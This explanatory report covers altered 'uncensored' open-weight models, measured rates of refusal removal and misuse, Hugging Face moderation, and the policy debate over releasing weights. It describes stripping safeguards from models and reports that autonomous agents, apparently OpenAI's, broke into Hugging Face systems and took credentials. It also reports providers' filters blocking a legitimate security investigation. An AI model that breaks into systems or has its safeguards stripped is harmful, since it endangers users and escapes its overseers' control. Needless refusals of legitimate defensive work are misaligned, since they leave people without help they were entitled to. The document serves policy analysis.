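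*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested more models, using 50 unsafe prompts on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. Twenty altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classifications matched the author's on 99.7% of a sample of 300. The test counted nonsense and software errors as failures to comply, so the altered models refused less than 20% of the time. Some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion, so a person with an ordinary computer can use a smaller, less capable model without getting more refusals.

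### Who uses them, and for what

Lin and colleagues searched for products that used uncensored models, including altered ones. They found 52 web applications, 229 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. Most of the GitHub programs offered unrestricted chat. The web applications offered erotic role-play and storytelling, as well as help with hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse. One web application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid \$19.99 a month.

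*Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives a higher figure for GitHub, 1,643 applications, but it used different searches and also counted programs that only recommend an uncensored model. It is unknown how much of the difference is due to growth.

These products are the best evidence that people misuse such models, and the sexual material involving children is serious misuse whether or not it leads to further harm. The evidence for other crimes is less complete. For example, a forum listing for a model that writes malicious code doesn't establish that anyone bought the model or that its code worked on a victim's computer.

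Reports about terrorism provide even less evidence. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a demonstration to members of Congress. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) involves deaths, but its summary attributes them to the use of chatbots, including jailbroken ones, and identifies no model with altered weights. Jailbreaking does not require access to a model's weights, since someone can jailbreak a closed model through its ordinary website.

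So there is very little documented harm that anyone has traced to an altered language model, and none of these accounts traces a completed attack to one. How reassuring is that? Suppose people commit $N$ harmful acts with altered models, and investigators trace each act to the model with probability $d$. The chance that they trace none is

$$(1-d)^N$$

The lack of known cases is fair evidence that altered models haven't yet contributed to many major attacks, but almost no evidence about everyday crime. Small frauds are probably hard to trace to a model, since a developer gets no record of what its model does on a home computer and the victim sees only a convincing message. To use invented numbers, if there were 50 frauds and each had a 1% chance of being traced to an altered model, there would be about a 60% chance that none were. A model's role in a terrorist attack is more likely to be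 found, because the police search the attacker's devices. If there were five attacks and each had a 50% chance of being traced, the chance that none were would be only about 3%.

People looking for uncensored models can also download malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November. The scan found five with hidden malware, including two advertised as uncensored. Users had downloaded the five 2,428 times. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI repository had likewise put their malware in a supposedly uncensored model, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). In both cases the danger came from a program packaged with the model, not from the model's answers.

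### The longer record of image models

Image-generating models have a longer history of documented abuse than language models. They usually have far fewer weights, so running and altering them at home became common earlier. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* excludes image models partly for this reason and notes that people routinely use them to make fraudulent deepfakes and pornographic images.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in December 2025 that the site hosted dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, and tools for making sexual images of a teenager. The intended victim can often be identified from the model itself, because its maker trained it on pictures of one person. Making the image also does most or all of the harm, whereas a language model's instructions for a crime do damage only if somebody carries them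 out, and by then there may be no trace of where they came from. This difference could explain much of the gap between the records for image models and language models, so the gap alone doesn't show that altered language models are harmless.

### What Hugging Face allows and removes

Hugging Face's rules depend largely on what a model is for. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from an archive of companies' terms, quotes bans on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a general-purpose model without refusals isn't obviously designed for either purpose.

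A stricter clause covers child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it "could be used to generate" such material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The clause concerns what a model can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Read literally, it would count against many altered models, such as the Gemma in the Financial Times test, because removing refusals increases this risk.

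Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it, according to the company's *Moderation* page. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing competing considerations in each context. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face may make it less prominent, ask the uploader to make it private, or restrict access to it. The company can also delete the model and suspend the account.

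In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that the same uploader still offered another altered version, whose name didn't mention attacks, to users who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders also still offered models openly advertised for cyberattacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

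Removing a model because of its label does little to limit access to its abilities if a similar model stays available under a blander name. But a ban on every altered model would also remove those used for security research or fiction. The company hasn't said publicly which altered models it allows, at least not in reply to Stokel-Walker.

### Why removal doesn't recall copies

Taking down a repository leaves existing copies working, as it would for gpt-oss, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

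In May 2025 Civitai, a site that specialises in image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had organised to save copies and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find the new copy. Hugging Face's search wouldn't have helped a moderator much, because the new pages didn't name the people depicted.

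A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But compressing a model changes its hash. Most altered language models already exist in several compressed versions, so a host that blocked one file would still have to find the rest by other means. Copies also move between sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms.

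Taking down altered models can still make them harder to find. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 of the 1,303 accounts that hosted such models served 85.8% of the recorded downloads, and five served 60.6%. Closing those accounts would probably cut casual downloads sharply for a while. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, concedes that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from giving everybody models with the safeguards already removed. Judging by the ten-minute test, that difference is smaller than it used to be.

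### When closed models refused to help

Open-weight models have also helped defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and accessed internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the investigation required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

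Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. It reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave its systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported the episode as a case of American safeguards hindering a defender.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicise the story, but its advice was fairly modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company did not report having to alter GLM-5.2, which had refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's tests. A provider could have avoided the problem by giving vetted investigators access with looser filters, but the investigators would have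 had to arrange this before the attack and send the log to an outside company.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know whether the attackers had used a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents.

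## What institutes, companies and researchers conclude should be done

Few people who argue about open-weight models dispute that whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's runtime controls. The companies that defended open weights in a public letter in July 2026 concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic didn't sign the letter, agrees. People in this debate disagree about what should be done, and their answers depend on harms and benefits that nobody has measured. Many of them also earn money from either open or closed models.

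### How the UK AI Security Institute sorts the measures

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that sells no models. Besides the model-based and scaffolding-based safeguards described earlier, its 2025 overview includes a third group, procedural measures, which a developer or auditor takes before, during or after a release.

| Kind | Measures | What someone who holds the weights can do about them |
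|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Curating the training data, tamper-resistant training, marks in the weights that help to trace a model | Try to undo them by changing the weights |
| Scaffolding-based | Filters, monitoring tools, watermarks and metadata on the output | Leave them out |
| Procedural | Audits with full access, documentation, staged release, checks on customers, withdrawing or replacing a model, not releasing it | Nothing about decisions made before release; ignore a later withdrawal |

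The Institute's researchers rated the measures and called the ratings their best guesses. They consider data curation one of the two most important measures because it reduces the risk of a release. They cite O'Brien and colleagues' finding that data filtering withstands harmful fine-tuning much better than defences added later. The Institute took part in that study, so it is recommending a method it helped to develop.

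Their other top recommendation is the full-access audit, in which outsiders can modify the model as well as question it. They value it for measuring the risk accurately, since worst-case tests require access to the weights. But an audit makes a model safer only if the developer is willing to change its plans when the result is bad. The Institute's list includes the simplest such change, which is to keep the weights private.

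### How mature the safeguards are

Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that technical mitigations for open-weight models "remain immature". The February 2026 edition doesn't repeat this verdict in its section on open-weight models, where Bengio and colleagues call the real-world effectiveness of such mitigations a key evidence gap.

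The 2026 edition is worded more cautiously but is hardly more optimistic. It notes that large developers have begun to use some of these techniques, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but that retraining can still disable safeguards. It also refers to fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor an open-weight model. Stephen Casper belonged to the writing group for both documents, so their agreement with Casper and colleagues' review is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

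The 2026 edition says it makes no specific policy recommendations, but Bengio and colleagues write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, including what bad actors could do by fine-tuning the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public, and treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because copies cross borders.

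### The industry letter of 24 July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering action against Chinese models. The industry responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

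Many of the signatories have an obvious interest. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, several signatories host such models for paying customers, and Hugging Face distributes them. The interests of Google and OpenAI are less clear, because they mainly sell closed models and restrictions on open ones would remove some of their competition. Their support is therefore a little more persuasive than Nvidia's, although not signing was also politically damaging, as Anthropic discovered. Google and OpenAI signed a little later than the others, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

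Most of the letter is about economics: lower costs, more competition, and customers who control their own data and models. Microsoft and the other signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition would be the wrong response.

One argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after it was broken into supports this, but it is a single case.

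The letter also argues that outside scrutiny makes models safer, as it has with open-source software, because more people can test an open-weight model, find its flaws and build safeguards for it. Public weights do help people find flaws, and much of the research in the preceding sections would have been impossible without them. But flaws are harder to fix in a released model than in software, because most software users have reason to install a correction, while someone who wants a model to misbehave has every reason to keep the flawed copy. Bengio and colleagues add that developers who build a released model into their own products inherit its flaws, and that its maker can't guarantee they will adopt an update.

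The third argument is that relying on a few closed services is risky. They can be broken into or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone relies on them, one failure affects everyone. The central control that lets a provider stop misuse also lets the provider, or a government, cut off legitimate users. When Anthropic shut down Mythos and Fable worldwide in June, users lost access even though the cause wasn't a technical failure. A company running downloaded weights could have kept working.

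Microsoft and its co-signatories want governments to fund shared datasets and tests, give researchers and start-ups more computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions". They would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". In their letter, they neither oppose testing before release nor ask governments to require it.

Some think tanks argue against restricting open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that these systems aren't inherently less secure and that American rules against them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that the effect of restrictions on innovation and liberty is currently a greater risk than any security problem. Cato is a libertarian organisation that opposes much regulation.

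### Amodei's reply

Amodei published his reply on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted most of the letter's economic case. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

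His largest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. This worry doesn't depend on open weights, because the government could keep its model secret. He therefore wants tighter limits on selling chips to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. To address misuse by criminals and terrorists, he proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China to take part. He thinks it might, because it doesn't want biological attacks either.

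Amodei rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Developing and distributing a defence, however, takes years even when it goes well, as he says it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He offers this as a worry to test, and he gives no measurements of either side in the statement.

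Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones, as Amodei acknowledges. Axios reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The accusation fits a ban better than Amodei's proposal, since mandatory tests would also apply to Anthropic.

Applying the same tests to closed and open-weight models could still affect their developers differently. If both kinds of model could provide too much information about dangerous viruses, the closed model's developer could add a filter, restrict biology to vetted customers and test the service again. A filter wouldn't help the open-weight developer, who would have to change the weights or withhold them. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Because runtime controls fail once weights are released, regulators would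 need to test the complete service for closed models and the modified weights for open ones, and far more open-weight models would fail. That would reflect a real difference in risk, but companies that depend on open models might still distrust a rule that sounds neutral.

Amodei does mention one way out, modular training of the kind used in GRAM.

### Sanfilippo's case that open weights are the mildest risk

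Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes online as antirez, created the database software Redis. (The company Redis signed the industry letter.) He believes AI could soon be very dangerous, possibly to the survival of humanity, but in a reply to Amodei he ranks open-weight models as the mildest of its risks.

He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, while it tests a new model or gives a few outsiders access. He cites the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of how this could happen. He also thinks leaks are more dangerous than releases. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, and one employee with access and bad intentions could make it as available as any open model. By contrast, companies release open models after testing them, and after people have used similarly capable models through an API for some time.

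The evidence partly supports Sanfilippo. Open models trail closed ones, so a release seldom introduces a new ability, though until then people have seen that ability only behind filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Sanfilippo's argument gives companies a strong reason to guard their weights, but it isn't a reason to think that publishing them is safer.

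antirez also relies on filtering. Once models become dangerous in biology, he says, developers can train open ones without certain branches of science. Someone could still supply the missing knowledge as text, but a model can read only so much at once, and he considers this limit a strong protection. It failed for single facts in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, but for long and complex work he may be right. Casper and colleagues find it plausible, though untested, that a model with knowledge of a subject would search and use sources better than one without.

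Sanfilippo thinks restricting access to models makes cybersecurity worse. Volunteers who maintain open-source software will find fewer bugs if a company leaves them out of its programme for defenders, while well-funded attackers will get strong models anyway or train open ones further. He wants an international safety organisation, recognised by governments, so that no company decides alone whether its model is safe enough. This would put closed developers under more outside control than the industry letter proposes.

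### Staged release and withholding

A developer can also widen access to a model in steps and watch what happens before releasing the weights, which it can't reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access from fully private to fully open. *Beyond the Binary* and other proposals for tiered release build on the same idea.

| Access | Runtime controls the developer keeps | What users and researchers go without |
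|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | All of them | Use in their own software, the weights |
| API | All of them | Running the model privately, examining or changing its weights |
| API with fine-tuning | Filters and monitoring; training may weaken refusals | Running the model privately, examining its weights |
| Weights for approved people | None on the recipients' machines; the developer chooses the recipients | Any access to the weights, for those not approved |
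| Weights for everyone | None | Nothing |

Casper and colleagues see the early stages of a release mainly as a chance to learn. A developer can look for unexpected uses, study possible harms, and adjust its safeguards or abandon the release. They add that a company that plans to keep its model closed wants to block harmful training data from its fine-tuning API, but one that plans to publish the weights will usually want to let customers upload what they like. It would accept some misuse in order to see what people would do with the public version while it can still intervene.

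It is uncertain how much a developer can learn this way. People with serious criminal plans have little reason to reveal them on a service that keeps records if they expect the weights in two months. A trial period without serious incidents is therefore weak evidence about determined attackers, though it may reveal a good deal about accidents and common misuse. The trial also can't replace a test of the modified weights, because it runs with the controls on.

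Giving the weights to approved people is the least stable stage of release, as the LLaMA leak showed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel nevertheless expect that developers might one day restrict some weights to verified users and approved purposes in high-stakes fields. They compare this to restricted medical databases and admit that such a scheme would need careful new design. Unlike copying one patient's record, however, copying the weights gives someone the whole model.

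Withholding a model's weights preserves every runtime control as long as nobody steals the weights. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a strong defence against many of the risks, and *Beyond the Binary* states it as a rule: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." Deciding what counts as safe is difficult, and *Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers base the decision on concrete criteria that others can test.

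Much of the harm from withholding model weights would fall on users and researchers. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Bengio and colleagues, so most universities and poorer countries can't make their own. With public weights, they can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, or have it write medical notes without sending patients' data to anyone. Safety research would suffer too. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. A developer could reduce this loss by giving researchers deeper access on its own servers, but it would then decide who may study the model and how.

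### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. The European Commission says that the Code's chapter on safety and security concerns only a small number of providers.

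Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, with no exception for open weights. They have to identify the risks, analyse them, and compare them with criteria for acceptable risk that they wrote down beforehand. If the risk is too high, they have to add safeguards and assess the model again.

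Signatories recognise, in one of the chapter's principles, that an assessment should consider the other software into which people may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, because this affects how well safeguards work. Some people will predictably run downloaded weights without a filter. On a natural reading, then, an open-weight provider can't count its own filter towards an acceptable result, though this isn't explicit in the principle.

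Duties after release are harder to apply. Under the chapter, providers should keep monitoring a model and reducing its risks. A company can do this while it hosts the model, but hardly at all once the weights are public.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the duty to keep standard documentation doesn't cover free, open-source models without systemic risk. Under a commitment that the institute also reproduces, signatories must protect a model's weights from theft unless the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This second exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it means that each stronger open-weight release reduces the number of closed models that companies have promised to protect.

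Bengio and colleagues name Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Their partial list includes none of the Chinese developers that make most of the leading open-weight models.

### What the US has proposed

American policy already favoured openness before the present dispute. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The report also advised the government to develop its ability to monitor these models and to act if they became more capable.

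On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on severe AI risks. It lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American media. In August the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary tests of cybersecurity risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three unnamed people, that the framework would exclude open-weight models. The White House had not published the framework, so these details depend on the sources. Xinhua adds that the government might review exempt models later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities.

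The exemption is an odd response to the loss of runtime controls, because the government would test only closed models, whose developers can still correct a mistake after release. One defence is that closed models reach new abilities first, so testing them gives several months' warning of what open models will be able to do. That warning would be less precise than a test of the open model itself, and it helps only if somebody acts on it.

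The policy was still in place in late November, when *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted a White House official on the administration's "strong support" for open weights. The administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models and to give American developers of open-weight models more computing power. These proposals concern trade, dependence on China and perhaps hidden flaws in the models, and none of them would make it harder for a criminal to run a downloaded model without a filter.

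### Added risk, defence and delay

A developer can't take back released weights, so it has to decide with incomplete information. A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Let $B$ be the benefit of releasing the weights and $p$ the probability that the model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, releasing it causes harm $H$ beyond what people could do anyway, minus the harm that defenders prevent with it. A period of restricted access would reveal the danger with probability $s$ but reduce the benefits by $c$.

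Immediate release is worth $B-pH$ on average. With a delay, the developer discovers the danger and withholds the weights with probability $ps$, and otherwise releases them, which is worth

$$(1-ps)B-p(1-s)H-c$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that delay is better if

$$ps(H-B)>c$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $B=10$, $H=1{,}000$ and $c=1$, and that the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and the trial a 50% chance of revealing it. The left side is then $0.02\times0.5\times990=9.9$, so waiting is clearly worth it. If the trial has only a 5% chance of revealing the danger, the left side falls to 0.99 and immediate release is very slightly better. If the chance is still 50% but $H$ is only 100, perhaps because a similar model is already available, the left side is 0.9 and immediate release is again better.

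Much of the dispute concerns $H$, including marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates beyond that from existing models and other technologies. OpenAI used this comparison for gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a European think tank, object that the baseline keeps changing and that the comparison relies on a company's internal judgement. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Each of these developers could truthfully say that its model added little to what was available. Bengio and colleagues, like Wallace and colleagues, worry that such small additions can accumulate.

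Estimates of how much risk a release adds also depend on the baseline. A comparison with closed models, such as OpenAI's with o3, leaves out the controls on those models. Compared with open models already on Hugging Face, the same release may add almost no risk. A government could also ask how much risk would remain if every developer followed the same rule, a question more useful for writing a law than for a single company's decision.

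The balance of attack and defence also affects $H$, and can make it negative. The letter and the reply could both be right about this balance, because they are partly about different subjects. The letter's claim about defenders concerns cybersecurity, where a maintainer who finds a flaw can fix it for everyone who installs the update. Amodei's strongest example concerns biology, where nobody can distribute a vaccine that way. Bengio and colleagues call the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI uncertain, and add that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release may therefore weaken the protection on services that have kept their runtime controls.

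If wide access favours attackers in some subjects but not others, developers could leave only the riskier subjects out of the models they release. A developer might publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but was never trained on virology. Amodei and Sanfilippo, who agree on little else about open weights, both consider removing dangerous knowledge promising. This approach offers less to anyone who thinks wide access to hacking ability also favours attackers.

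The disagreement about delay is partly about who has to prove their case. The letter calls for protections against demonstrated harms, which spares developers from rules based on mistaken fears. But when a harm comes from released weights, it is demonstrated only after copies have spread. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important, and the EU's Code allows for precaution where data are too poor for a complete assessment. Under the inequality, irreversibility justifies waiting only if somebody expects to learn something during the delay, so a two-month pause for serious tests of the modified weights is much easier to defend than an indefinite one.

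More evidence may change some minds. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions, but they can't be tested until such an attack happens.
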